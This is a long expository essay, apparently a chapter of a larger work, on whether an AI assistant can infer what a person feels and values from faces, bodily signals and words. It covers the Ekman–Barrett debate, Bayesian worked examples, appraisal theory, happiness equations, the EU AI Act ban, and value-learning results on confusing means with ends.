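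### Ekman's basic emotions

The idea that a face can identify an emotion owes much to Ekman's work in Papua New Guinea. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* recounts how he asked people from a community with no written language to show the faces they would make in various situations, such as the death of a child. American viewers recognised the emotions in these faces, and the Papua New Guineans recognised the emotions in faces posed by Americans. Many researchers concluded that anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise are "basic emotions" with facial signals that all humans share.

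In the experiment behind the first of these results, as Barrett and colleagues describe it, 34 American students watched videos of nine people and chose from six emotion words. They picked the intended word 73% of the time for happiness, 68% for sadness, 51% for anger, 46% for disgust, 27% for surprise and 18% for fear. Random guessing would be right about 17% of the time, so the students did no better than chance on fear.

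Supporters of the basic-emotion view think each emotion has a typical expression, around which actual expressions vary. For anger, it is a furrowed brow, wide eyes and tightened lips. If an angry person smiles, supporters attribute the smile to something separate from the anger, such as a rule of politeness or an effort to hide it. Keltner, a psychologist on this side of the dispute, has objected in a reply to Barrett that Darwin claimed universality only for the specific set of expressions he had studied.

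Lisa Feldman Barrett and others who reject this view regard the variation as part of the emotion. A man who is angry at an official but needs to get past the desk may do better with a smile than a scowl. On this account, the smile is part of his anger in that situation, not a cover for an angry face, and another situation would have produced a different expression. If manners do hide a typical expression, a sharper camera might catch traces of it. Otherwise, the assistant needs more information about the situation, and a better picture of the face will help much less.

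### How often angry people scowl

Barrett and colleagues examined the published evidence on two main questions: how often people make the expected face when they feel an emotion (reliability), and whether they make that face only when they feel that emotion (specificity).

A meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants measured how reliably people make the expected face when they feel an emotion. Experimenters recorded people's faces while showing them films or pictures, or putting them through events, that were likely to cause an emotion. On average, people made the expected face in 22% of emotional episodes, with a range from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. The strength of the expression and the measure of the emotion correlated at 0.31. Chance alone would not produce these results, but in most episodes people did not make the expected face.

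People don't scowl most of the time when they are angry, according to Barrett's figures, though these vary. She told the University of Wisconsin–Madison's Waisman Center (2019) that people scowl about 25% of the time when angry. Northeastern University's *Do not rely on facial expressions for how people are feeling* gives 30%, and her essay *Darwin Was Wrong* gives about 35%. The essay also counts partial scowls, which may explain some of the difference.

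We don't know how often people scowl when they are not angry. Barrett and colleagues give no rate because most of the studies never reported one. But people also scowl when they concentrate, are confused or have indigestion. Smiles are also ambiguous. In two field studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, 8 of 55 winners made a Duchenne smile in one study and 25 of 119 did in the other. Facing an audience predicted the smile better than the happiness fighters later reported. People can also make a Duchenne smile on purpose.

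These figures may understate the connection between faces and feelings. Researchers must know who is angry to judge whether a scowl matches the feeling, and no instrument can measure anger independently of human judgement. Most studies rely on what participants say they felt, or on the experimenter's belief that a film makes people angry. If someone in the angry group was bored, her calm face counts against the connection even though it matched what she felt. A film clip in a laboratory may also cause milder anger than a quarrel at home.

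### What a scowl is worth

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 30% of angry people scowl, that 10% of other people do, and that 10% of people are angry at any given moment. Out of 1,000 people, 100 are angry and 30 of those scowl. Another 90 of the 900 who aren't angry scowl too. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a person who scowls is angry:

P(angry | scowl) = (0.30 × 0.10) / (0.30 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.90) = 0.03 / 0.12 = 25%.

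The scowl raises the probability of anger from 10% to 25%, so it is evidence of anger, but three out of four people who scowl are not angry. A calm face is weaker evidence because it lowers the probability only from 10% to about 8% (70 of the 880 people who don't scowl are angry).

The probability that a scowl means anger depends heavily on the situation. In a quarrel where half the people are angry, it is 75%. The rate of scowling among people who aren't angry matters as much, but it is missing from the research. If that rate were 2% instead of 10%, the original probability would rise from 25% to about 63%.

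At the resident's desk, a frown could even make anger slightly less likely. Suppose she frowns 40% of the time when she is writing contentedly but only 30% of the time when she is angry, because anger makes her get up and walk about. The assistant could learn this only from her, since an average over thousands of strangers would lead it to treat her frown as evidence of anger.

### Regularities across cultures

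The best evidence against Barrett's scepticism comes from large collections of video. Cowen, Keltner and colleagues (2021), in *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, used a neural network to find 16 kinds of facial expression in everyday recordings and examined the social contexts in which each occurred, such as weddings and sports competitions. According to Google Research's *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* (2021), the collection contained six million public videos from 144 countries. Each expression was associated with its own pattern of contexts, and 70% of these associations held across 12 regions of the world.

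This pattern would not appear if people in different cultures moved their faces in unrelated ways, so the study is evidence against any theory that expressions are mostly local custom. But nobody asked the people in the videos how they felt. The data would look the same whether guests smile at weddings because weddings make them happy or because guests are supposed to smile.

The labels are also a problem. Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game* reports that the network learned from English-speaking raters in India. Cosmos' *Do facial expressions transcend culture* reports Barrett's objection that the researchers gave these raters emotion words such as "anger" instead of descriptions such as "scowl". The study could therefore find that scowls appear in similar situations everywhere and report this as a finding about anger. Its own results show that a label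 can be far from the feeling, since expressions the network classed as pain appeared with music as well as with weightlifting.

*Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* compares what people in six countries take facial expressions to mean. It identifies 28 patterns of facial movement with distinct meanings in at least one country. Twelve, including those for anger, boredom, pain and tiredness, had matching meanings in all six. This agreement could help a designer who wants software to interpret faces as people generally do, but it doesn't show that people generally interpret them correctly.

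The webcam study by Cowen, Brooks and colleagues did ask people about their feelings. Participants recorded their own faces while watching short videos of things such as births, funerals, practical jokes and landscapes. They chose what they felt from a list of 34 emotions and rated the strength of each from 1 to 100. The researchers tried to predict the reported emotions from the faces, using 45,231 recorded reactions to 2,185 videos.

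Predictions from a single American viewer's face had a correlation of 0.26 with what American viewers reported on average. For Japanese viewers, the correlation was 0.14. When the researchers averaged the faces of everyone who watched a given video, the correlations rose to 0.70 and 0.80. Cowen and colleagues conclude that faces reveal a lot about how groups feel but only a modest amount about how individuals feel.

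Averaging helps so much because, in their formula, the ratio of signal to noise grows in proportion to the number of people. One American reaction captured 14.5% of the relevant variation in the average reaction, so its ratio was 0.145/0.855, or about 0.17. Averaging ten reactions raises the ratio to 1.7 and the share captured to 1.7/2.7, or 63%. A single Japanese reaction captured 3.1%, and ten would capture about 24%.

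The assistant can watch the resident's face through ten visits instead of one, and averaging those readings reduces random noise, such as a yawn or a bad camera angle. But if she smiles at every guest out of good manners, her politeness will distort the average as much as it distorts a single reading.

The study also leaves open how well a face reveals a person's own feelings, because for these correlations the researchers always compared one person's face with the report of somebody else who had watched the same video. If a woman wept at a wedding scene because of her own divorce, and said so, her face would have counted as a poor prediction even though it showed what she felt. The figure of 0.26 could therefore understate how well a face reveals that person's feelings. It could also be too high for life at home, because the researchers told participants to use their faces expressively so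 that others could understand what they felt. They added this instruction after people in early trials said they had held back their expressions.

*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, a study from Barrett's side, also used performances. According to Northeastern University's *You can't determine emotion from someone's facial movements*, three experts coded the facial movements in 604 photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. The actors used varied faces for the same emotion, and only fear, happiness and surprise showed moderate reliability and specificity. Viewers also judged a face differently once they had read the scenario. Because the actors were performing, the study is evidence about how skilled people choose to show emotion and how audiences interpret them. It is evidence against the stereotyped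 faces on which many systems have been trained, but it doesn't establish how people look when they feel an emotion.

In a discussion of his essay *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that Barrett and Ekman are partly talking about different things. Some reactions, such as laughing, vomiting and perhaps a fleeting Duchenne smile, are innate behaviours. Emotion concepts, such as "happiness", are learned categories that may divide up experience differently across cultures. Byrnes thinks Ekman's claims are mostly sound if "emotion" is replaced with "innate behaviour". A commenter replied that most people use "emotion" to mean something felt, which this account leaves out, and gave nervous laughter as an example of a universal reaction without happiness.

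Both sides could accept that some movements come easily to all humans and that no movement has a single meaning. For the assistant, the remaining disagreement is about how much weight it should give a face before it knows anything else about the situation. On the present figures for individuals, the assistant should give a face little weight.

### Manners, culture and disability

People control their expressions for each other's sake. A hostess smiles at a guest who has stayed too long, and a nurse keeps a calm face while treating a bad wound. Strong feelings can also produce expressions that don't seem to match them. *Anger and Sadness Expressions Situated in Both Positive and Negative Contexts* mentions tears of joy at a birth, footballers who look furious when they have won, and people who smile when embarrassed. A system that classed the tears as sadness would record the birth as a harm.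 And once people know that a machine acts on their expressions, some will fake them to influence it, which is a problem for any system that treats feelings as its goal.

Cultures differ in how strongly people show what they feel. In the webcam study, many expressions, including those of joy and disgust, were much weaker in Japan than in North America and Europe. A model trained in one country did poorly in the other, but its predictions improved greatly once the researchers measured each expression against the average and spread for its own country. This suggests that the expressions had similar meanings but differed in strength. The Japanese group had only 61 people, so it may not represent Japan well.

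An assistant could make the same correction for one person. Suppose the resident's brightness averages 20 on some scale, with a standard deviation of 5, while her livelier neighbour averages 50, with a standard deviation of 15. A reading of 30 is then two standard deviations above normal for the resident and more than one below normal for the neighbour. A serious drawback is that if the resident has been miserable all year, her average includes that misery, and the assistant will count her as normal on an ordinary miserable day.

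Some people's faces don't make the expressions that the software is built to detect. Parkinson's disease can stiffen the face so that a person who is enjoying herself looks blank, and a stroke can paralyse one side of it. Facial muscles also vary among healthy people, some of whom lack parts of them. Barrett and colleagues found at most weak evidence that people born blind make the expected expressions. Asking people how they feel doesn't solve this for everyone, because some have alexithymia, difficulty putting their emotions into words. If the training data included few people like these, a system's average accuracy can't be used to judge how well it works for them.

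### Signals from the body

A pulse is harder to fake than a smile, and a watch can record it all day. Sensors can also measure breathing, skin temperature and skin conductance, which rises with slight increases in sweat. Nobody has to judge by eye whether these have gone up or down, but interpreting a change involves guesswork.

The sweat glands and the heart respond to the part of the nervous system that prepares the body for action, so their signals track arousal, or how stirred up a person is, better than valence. If the resident's pulse jumps to 110 when the doorbell rings, the assistant can't tell from that alone whether she is delighted, afraid, or has just hurried down the stairs. The muscles of the brow and cheek give better clues to valence, and electrodes can pick up contractions in them that are too small to see. But a person will tolerate only a few electrodes on her face. Barrett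 and colleagues found 123 published articles that used the method. Most measured only one to six muscles, and none recorded natural expressions in everyday life.

Bodily signals are no better than faces at distinguishing one emotion from another. Barrett and colleagues cite summaries of hundreds of experiments that found no dependable bodily pattern for anger or any other emotion category. Skin conductance, for example, can rise, fall or stay the same during anger. Individual studies often report patterns that distinguish emotions, but other studies fail to replicate them, even with the same methods and population. Brain scan findings have also been hard to replicate. There may still be patterns that depend on the situation or that current instruments are too crude to detect.

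Researchers can't easily check measures of arousal against what people say, either. When the webcam study compared English and Japanese reports about the same videos, ratings of valence correlated at 0.74 and ratings of several specific emotions, such as amusement and fear, at over 0.9, but ratings of arousal didn't correlate at all. People who speak different languages may mean different things by arousal, or may notice it differently.

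A pulse is still useful alongside other evidence. If the resident says she was glad to see her friend, her pulse may help the assistant judge how glad she was, unless she had just climbed the stairs.

### Reading words and situations

A language model that reads a conversation can use context that a camera doesn't capture, because people often describe what has happened and why it matters to them. Suppose the resident types, "He's not coming on Thursday." A system that scored each word separately would detect little emotion. A language model could infer disappointment if she had mentioned baking him a cake, or relief if she had said she was behind on her chapter.

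*EmoLLM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds this reasoning into a dialogue model. Before it replies, the model lists the facts and infers what the user needs. It then works out how the facts bear on those needs, derives an emotion from that appraisal and chooses a way to respond. The model thus reconstructs the causes of the feeling from the person's words instead of observing the feeling itself.

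The model trains with a simulated user, however, so no real person's feelings enter the training reward. After each reply, the model predicts how the user's needs, appraisals and emotions would change, and a second model judges whether the prediction is plausible and fits the context. In role-play tests based on a set of empathetic conversations, the score for empathic appropriateness rose from 3.84 for the original model to 4.92. This is evidence that the model's replies fit a common understanding of how people react. A user who is relieved when most people would be hurt might get worse treatment from a model that has learnt to treat such reactions as implausible.

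To test whether a model infers feelings from people and not just from their situations, researchers would have to ask each person privately how she felt and compare her answer with the model's guess. They would also need to know how accurate a guess can be without observing her. If 80% of people enjoy a visit from an old friend, a program that always answers "pleased" is right 80% of the time without using any information about the person visited. The same problem arises with systems that combine video, voice and text. Such a system may label a guest happy mainly because the background shows a wedding, and it will then be wrong about the one guest who is unhappy, whose feelings were the most useful to know.

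Detecting a user's feelings from a model's internal activity still depends on who labelled the data. Interpretability researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict some property, such as whether the user is sad, from that activity. If the probe succeeds, the activity differs between conversations labelled sad and the rest. When outside readers supplied the labels, the probe has found how the model represents readers' judgments. Only labels from the users themselves could connect the activity to what they felt. Researchers could also alter the activity to see whether the replies change, since a model can carry information about a user's mood without using it.

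### The European ban

The European Union has restricted emotion recognition by law, partly because of these scientific doubts. Article 5 of its 2024 AI Act forbids companies to sell or use AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and exempts systems with a medical or safety purpose.

The recitals, which set out the reasons for the law, express "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of such systems. They note that expressions vary considerably between cultures and situations, and even within one person. They list limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability as shortcomings, the same three terms Barrett and colleagues used in 2019. The recitals also give reasons that better science wouldn't remove: the systems are intrusive, they can lead to discrimination, and an employee or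 pupil is in a poor position to refuse.

The Act defines emotion recognition by its use of biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a pulse. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines conclude that a program that infers feelings only from the content of written text falls outside the ban. Pain and tiredness don't count as emotions under the Act, so a system may warn a pilot that he is falling asleep. Software may also detect that someone is smiling, as long as nobody uses it to infer that she is happy. The Commission reads the medical exception narrowly and would not let an employer monitor staff for stress or burnout, even to protect their health.

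Outside workplaces and education, the Act generally permits emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk, and it requires anyone who uses such a system to tell the people exposed to it. These rules would cover the resident's assistant if it watched only her. Her home is also a workplace for a visiting agency nurse, so the ban would apply if the agency used the same camera to judge the nurse's mood.

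## From a feeling to what caused it and how much it matters

Even if the camera makes no mistakes and the assistant knows the resident felt disappointed at ten past three on Tuesday, it can't yet plan her Thursday. It has to work out what disappointed her, what she had hoped for instead, and whether she lost something important or was only surprised. Psychologists have a theory of how events lead to feelings, and an observer can use it in reverse to infer what a person wants and believes from what they feel.

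### How an appraisal produces a feeling

Appraisal theories trace a feeling to the person's own judgement of an event, so very different events can cause the same feeling. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) repeats earlier psychologists' example that a parent's death and a child's birth can both sadden someone who sees each as the loss of something valued. The theories disagree about which judgements matter, but common ones are whether the person wanted the event, whether they expected it and who caused it.

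The theory can be written as a function:

feeling = f(outcome, desire, expectation, belief)

The outcome is what happened, desire is what she wanted to happen, and expectation is how likely she thought that outcome was. Belief is what she thinks the situation is, including who caused it. If the friend cancels on Thursday, she will probably be disappointed if she wanted to see him and relieved if she didn't. She may be angry if she thinks he got a better invitation, even if he is ill.

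These judgements predict people's emotions much better than chance. Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023), in *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, describe a classifier that received people's ratings of 25 appraisals for 6,000 real events. It picked the emotion the person had reported, out of 14 options, in 51% of cases. Random guessing would be right about 7% of the time.

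### Working backwards

Inferring a person's wants and beliefs from her emotional reaction is known as reverse appraisal. Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2018), in *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind*, express it with Bayes' rule:

P(desire, belief | expression, event) ∝ P(expression | desire, belief, event) × P(desire, belief)

Here "belief" includes expectation. The last factor is how plausible a combination of desire and belief was before the observer saw her face. The factor before it is how likely someone with that desire and belief would be to make this face at this event. Multiplying these two factors for each combination and rescaling the results to add up to one gives the probability of each combination given her face.

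Suppose the friend calls to cancel and the resident's face falls. The assistant considers whether she wanted the visit and whether she expected him to come, and starts by treating all four combinations as equally likely. It also remembers that she looked cheerful that morning when she glanced at the calendar. The likelihoods below are invented.

| Combination | Chance her face falls at the call | Probability after the call | Chance she looks cheerful beforehand | Probability after both |
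|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted the visit, expected him | 0.8 | 53% | 0.7 | 82% |
| Wanted the visit, expected him to cancel | 0.5 | 33% | 0.1 | 7% |
| Didn't want it, expected him | 0.1 | 7% | 0.1 | 1% |
| Didn't want it, expected him to cancel | 0.1 | 7% | 0.6 | 9% |

Her reaction to the call makes it 87% likely that she wanted the visit, but only 60% likely that she expected him. Her earlier cheerfulness raises the probability that she expected him to 84%. The assistant learned a lot about her desire from a single facial expression but little about her belief, because people tend to look unhappy when they lose something they want, whether or not they expected the loss.

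### What observers can infer from a face

*Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions* (Wu, Baker and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people reason this way. In the first experiment, 52 online participants read about Grace, who learns that a plane has crashed on a route her coworker John often flies. Grace wants John either to live or to die, and she believes he was either on that plane or on a safe one. Participants learned John's fate, saw a photograph of Grace's face when she heard the news, and rated the four combinations of desire and belief.

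With two possible fates for John, the story had eight versions. Participants generally inferred Grace's desire but identified her belief correctly in only two versions. They paid little attention to whether she looked surprised, although other people who saw the same faces without the story could detect the surprise. Wu and colleagues suggest that participants may have taken the surprise as a sign of stronger happiness or sadness.

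In the next experiment, 57 new participants also saw Grace's face before she knew what had happened to John. If her face changed from happy to sad, she must have expected a different outcome. In all eight versions, participants gave the correct combination the highest rating. Children also find desires easier to infer than beliefs. In *Inferring Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Reactions to Anticipated and Observed Events* (Wu and Schulz, 2017), when a character's face stayed equally positive or negative throughout, five-year-olds could infer her desires but not consistently her beliefs.

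Even babies can learn something from another person's surprise alone. In *Expecting the Unexpected*, infants aged 12 to 18 months looked longer at an improbable event than at a probable one. This difference shrank or reversed when they had first seen someone else look surprised, which suggests that they took the surprise as a sign that the person's prediction had failed.

An assistant should therefore watch the resident while she waits for the doorbell as well as after she opens the door. Her actions also affect the inference. In Wu's last two experiments, Grace puts white powder in John's coffee, believing either that it is sugar or that it is poison. The formula then needs another factor, P(action | desire, belief), because someone who wants John to live is unlikely to give him what she thinks is poison. When Grace's action fit her desire and belief, participants inferred both from a single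 facial expression.

The same assumption misled them when her action made no sense. In one version, Grace wanted John to live and thought the powder was poison, but put it in his coffee anyway, then looked pleased and surprised when he survived. Participants correctly inferred that she wanted him to live but wrongly inferred that she thought the powder was sugar. Even when they also saw her earlier expression, they favoured the right combination of belief and desire in only one of the four versions like this. Wu and colleagues note that people do act against their desires under coercion, addiction or compulsion. If the resident admits a visitor she dreads because her daughter insists, an assistant that expects everyone to act sensibly could wrongly infer that she has a reason to welcome him.

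The Bayesian model made nearly the same judgements as the participants, with correlations of at least 0.95 in the main experiments. Without the expressions, the correlations fell to between 0.09 and 0.53. Wu and colleagues also tested a model that learned direct associations between visible features, such as a happy face and a death, and the participants' judgements. Its median correlation on new cases was 0.58, compared with 0.96 for the Bayesian model. People seem to use a theory of what causes feelings, so a system that only learned to count smiles as good would lack part of what a human observer knows.

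These results show how observers reason, but not how often they are right about real people. The experimenters decided what Grace wanted and believed, then designed her facial expressions on the assumption that people look pleased when they get what they want. Participants could infer her desire correctly by making the same assumption. They also had only two desires and two beliefs to choose from, whereas a frown in the resident's kitchen could have hundreds of explanations.

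### Guilt, envy and other people's money

To run the inference on richer cases, an observer needs a better account of what people feel given particular desires and beliefs. Houlihan and colleagues built one for a British game show in which two players each secretly choose to split or steal a pot of money. If both split, each gets half. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, they get nothing.

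The model first uses a player's choice to infer what he wants and expects, including how much he cares about money, fairness and his reputation. It then calculates how he would judge the outcome in terms of what he gained, how this differed from what he expected, and what would have happened if either player had chosen differently. Finally, it converts these judgements into predictions for 20 emotions, using a mapping it learned from 554 people's predictions about the game.

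Houlihan and colleagues compared the model with the predictions of 1,512 other people, who saw a photograph and a short description of each player. Agreement was 0.854 on a scale where 1 means identical predictions. It fell to 0.762 when the model could not infer a player's motives from his choice, and to 0.663 when it accounted only for money. People expected a player who split the pot and took half to feel about as much joy as one who stole all of it, but less guilt.

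An assistant that considered only money would misread an uneasy winner, perhaps concluding that he didn't care for money when he was actually ashamed of how he got it. However, Houlihan and colleagues modelled what observers expect players to feel, and did not test whether real players feel that way.

Rutledge, de Berker and colleagues (2016), in *The social contingency of momentary subjective well-being*, asked participants how happy they were during a task in which a partner also received rewards. On average, unequal outcomes made participants less happy, even when they had received more than the partner. The size of this effect in each participant predicted how generous they would be in a separate game. If the resident looks troubled after good news, the cause may be her sister's bad news the same day.

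### Ten pounds and two faces

In 2014, Robb Rutledge and colleagues published an equation for how happiness changes from moment to moment while people gamble. According to *Between Pleasure and Contentment*, they compared several formulas and this one fitted best. *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms* gives it in the following form, where each sum runs over all trials j up to the present trial t:

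Happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ γ^(t−j) CR_j + w₂ Σ γ^(t−j) EV_j + w₃ Σ γ^(t−j) RPE_j

CR is a certain reward that the person chose instead of a gamble. EV is the expected value, or average return, of a gamble she chose. RPE is the reward prediction error, which is what the gamble paid minus that average. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ show how strongly each affects her happiness, and w₀ is her baseline mood. The forgetting factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so recent events count for more. At γ = 0.6, for example, an event has about 8% of its original effect five trials later.

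To see what the equation implies, take two people who each receive £10 from a gamble. One expected nothing and the other expected £20, so their prediction errors are +10 and −10. With illustrative weights of 0.2 for expected value and 0.6 for prediction error, the changes in happiness are:

- first person: 0.2 × 0 + 0.6 × 10 = +6
- second person: 0.2 × 20 + 0.6 × (−10) = −2

Two people each gain £10, and one smiles while the other frowns. An assistant that judged only by their expressions would conclude that the money had helped one and harmed the other, although both are £10 better off.

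How far this happens depends on the weights. Because the payment equals the expected value plus the error, the two terms can be rearranged:

w₂ × EV + w₃ × RPE = w₂ × payment + (w₃ − w₂) × RPE

If the two weights were equal, only the payment would matter and both people would feel the same. The more w₃ exceeds w₂, the more the feeling reflects surprise. In this example, the second person falls below his baseline only if w₃ is more than twice w₂. An assistant could work out the payment from the feeling if it also knew the weights and what each person had expected, but not from the feeling alone.

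*A link between age, affect, and predictions?* describes more evidence for the role of prediction errors. In one study, a drug that raises dopamine levels strengthened their effect on happiness. The paper also warns against generalising from gambling, because people in studies of perception tend to feel better when their predictions succeed. A gambler likes an error that brings more money than he expected, but someone trying to make out a shape in the fog may just want to be right.

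The strength of a feeling may also be a poor guide to how much is at stake. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge (2020) used tasks in which the size of a reward was unrelated to its probability. People's happiness depended on how wrong they had been about the chance of winning, an error they could learn from, and not on how far the amount differed from what they expected. If this holds outside the laboratory, the resident might react as strongly to an unexpected postcard as to an unexpected legacy. But the tasks were short and the rewards small, and most people would probably react more strongly to the legacy.

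### Why steady benefits stop showing

Expectations change with experience, so feelings that depend on them fade. This is one explanation of adaptation, the tendency to get used to good and bad circumstances. Suppose each weekly visit is worth 10 to the resident, who at first expects nothing, and after each visit her expectation moves halfway towards what she received. Her prediction errors over the first five visits are then 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 and about 0.6, although every visit is equally good.

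If the visits stop, her next error will be close to −10. Her distress will show the assistant how much the visits matter to her, which it couldn't tell from months of mild contentment. The assistant shouldn't withdraw things she values in order to measure them, but it can learn from accidental interruptions, such as a week when the friend has a cold.

In Rutledge's equation, some of the benefit remains in her mood because the expected value of each visit still counts through w₂. The equation also allows for lasting differences between people in the baseline, w₀. *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms* tested whether this baseline was related to symptoms of depression. An assistant that measured each reading only against the person's own average would remove this baseline from its data.

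*Mood as Representation of Momentum* similarly treats mood over longer periods as the cumulative effect of unexpected outcomes. On this view, someone whose poor circumstances are improving may be in a better mood than someone whose comfortable circumstances are getting worse. If the assistant used mood to decide which of them to help, it could choose the wrong person. However, laboratory gambling lasts minutes and experimenters tell people the odds, so applying the same mathematics to months of companionship is an extrapolation.

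Another open question is whether a benefit becomes smaller when it no longer excites anyone. A hedonist should say it does, if the pleasure really has faded. But the resident may be just as comfortable in her chair beside her friend, and may only have stopped feeling lucky. Someone who values friendship for its own sake can say the later visits are worth more than the first, because the friendship has grown.

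### Feelings follow beliefs

Red Riding Hood is cheerful as she approaches the cottage because she thinks the wolf in the bed is her grandmother. Wu and colleagues mention an experiment in which four- and five-year-olds understood this false belief but still said she was scared. The children gave her the feeling that fitted what they knew rather than what she believed. An assistant that knew about the wolf could make the opposite mistake by taking her cheerfulness as evidence that the visit was good for her.

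Her feelings do show that she is fond of her grandmother. A feeling based on a false belief can still be good evidence of what a person wants, as long as the observer knows what she believes. If the resident weeps after reading in a letter that her grandson has failed an exam, the assistant learns that his success matters to her, even if the letter is mistaken. It doesn't learn whether he failed. Her tears are therefore a reason to find out what happened, and the assistant needs to know more than that she is upset to work out how to help.

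Her delight at a stranger's investment offer shows that she wants the money or the security, and perhaps that she likes having someone to talk to, but it doesn't show that the investment is sound.

Beliefs also affect how people interpret their own bodily sensations. Sennesh and Ramstead (2025), in *An Affective-Taxis Hypothesis for Alignment and Interpretability*, point out that a person may experience a fast heartbeat as romantic attraction or as the result of exercise, depending on what she believes. The resident could mistake the effect of climbing the stairs for excitement about her guest, and even an assistant that read her excitement perfectly would repeat her mistake.

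### Means and ends

A person can also be pleased about something only because of what it leads to. In reinforcement learning, a state's reward is what it is worth in itself, and its value is the total reward that someone can expect from that state onwards. For example, a dull bus ride to a concert has a low reward but a high value.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how badly a system can go wrong if it confuses means with ends. In their opening example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste, her assistant should cook vegetables more often. If she dislikes the taste and only wants to be healthy, the assistant should look for healthier ice cream. They prove that when people choose partly based on what they expect to follow, a common method of learning from comparisons will, under certain conditions, recover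 the value of each state instead of its reward.

Their central mathematical example has three states, which we can apply to the resident's trips to see her sister. An ordinary day is worth 0, a day of packing is worth −1 because she finds it tiring, and a day with her sister is worth 20. A chance to travel comes up every hundred days on average, so a full cycle takes about 102 days and brings 19 points, or about 0.19 a day.

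Her face lights up when she packs because she is thinking of her sister, but the assistant assigns a reward of +1 to packing itself. It then calculates that the full cycle brings 21 points in 102 days, or about 0.21 a day, while packing every day brings 1 a day. The highest-scoring policy is therefore to keep her packing forever and never let her leave. In reality she would lose a point every day, the worst possible result in this example. Marklund and colleagues prove that even slightly confusing reward with value has this effect when the real reward is large enough and the opportunities to reach it are rare enough.

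Their results are about choices, but feelings can help reveal a mistake over time. After a few days of packing without a trip, the resident would stop looking pleased. An assistant could notice this and correct its estimate only if it kept updating it, rather than fixing the reward in advance. Her pleasure in packing was real, even though it depended on a belief about the trip, so a hedonist would count it as part of her good, but only for as long as it lasted.

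### Why behaviour alone cannot settle what a person wants

A designer who tried to avoid these complications by ignoring feelings and learning from what people do would face a mathematical obstacle. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann describe a person as a reward function R, which represents her goals, and a planner p, which turns those goals into actions and includes all her habits and mistakes. An observer sees only her behaviour, p(R), and many different pairs of p and R produce exactly the same behaviour.

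For example, the resident lets the phone ring. Perhaps she dislikes phone calls and is acting sensibly. Perhaps she loves them, but her planner always makes her do the opposite of what would serve her goals. Or perhaps she has no goals, and her planner just produces whatever she does. Each explanation can fit everything she ever does, so more observation cannot show which is right.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't solve this problem, because the absurd explanations are about as simple as any that fit the behaviour. The true explanation is likely to be more complicated, since it has to include a real person's particular biases. An observer must therefore assume something about how people's goals relate to their mistakes, and can't get that assumption from behaviour alone.

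If we assume that people look unhappy about what they don't want, then a resident who looks unhappy whenever she misses a call probably didn't want to miss it. Under the same assumption, the gasp of the man with amnesia and two toasters revealed a harm that his choices did not. Formally, the observer now has a third unknown besides the resident's goals and her planner, which is the rule that connects goals to expressions. If all three were reversed, she would love missing calls, choose actions that work against her goals and frown when delighted, and the camera would record the same behavior and expressions.

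Nobody believes this about the resident, with good reason. Babies lick their lips at sweet things before anyone could have taught them to, and people pull away from what burns them. It is much easier to defend the assumptions that pain is bad and that grimaces tend to accompany it than to list every way human planning goes wrong. Feelings can therefore greatly reduce the ambiguity in practice, but only because the observer already knows something about how feelings relate to what is good or bad for people.

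### Does affect encode what people value?

Sotala proposes that human values are concepts the brain has learned to associate with reward, and that the pleasant or unpleasant feeling attached to each concept at least partly encodes the brain's value function. An AI system could then map what a person finds rewarding and how she feels about different ideas, and use this map to predict how she would judge situations she has never faced.

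His evidence is that feelings change in the ways a value function should. Rats normally dislike very salty water but come to like it when their bodies lack salt. Someone who is assaulted may later feel fear at the thought of walking down the street where it happened. A person who is afraid of snakes may start to dread zoos, then any conversation that could lead to an invitation to a zoo. A reinforcement learner spreads value backwards in a similar way, from an outcome to the states that tend to precede it.

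The fear of invitations also shows a weakness in the proposal. If a feeling encodes the brain's estimate of value, it also includes the brain's mistakes. The assistant still has to decide whether the resident's dread reflects what she cares about or an error she would like to be rid of, just as it would if it were learning from her behaviour. Her warm feelings about packing would encode the value of what packing leads to, so an assistant that treated them as the reward for packing itself would mistake a means for an end.

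Sotala distinguishes instrumental values, which lose their appeal when they stop leading to the original reward, from intrinsic values, which keep their appeal. This suggests a partial test. If the resident still enjoys something after it has stopped being useful, she may value it for its own sake. But the test takes time, and a lingering phobia would also pass it.

Sotala acknowledges that feelings of liking may not contain the whole value function, because people can want things without liking them. He focuses on liking because he thinks the things people enjoy matter more than compulsions, though he calls this a preliminary conjecture. He also says the framework doesn't fully explain inner conflict and isn't yet specific enough to make new predictions. A critic could add that even if the brain compares everything on a single scale of feeling, people usually mean something broader by their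 "values", such as commitments they would defend even when they don't feel like keeping them.

Sennesh and Ramstead start from a much simpler animal, such as a worm crawling towards food. Movement towards or away from something in the environment is called taxis. Their affective-taxis hypothesis is that valence first evolved to guide this movement, and that evolution later adapted the same mechanism to regulate the body's internal state. They suggest that modelling how such feelings arise could provide the constraint that behaviour does not.

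In their model of the worm *C. elegans*, the signal at each moment is

r(t) = d/dt log γ(z(t))

where z(t) is the worm's position and γ is the concentration of an attractive substance there. The logarithm makes the signal respond to relative change. A rise in concentration from 1 to 2 produces the same total signal as a rise from 10 to 20, and a worm that stays at 20 gets no signal at all. Here adaptation is part of how the sensors work, even without any learned expectation.

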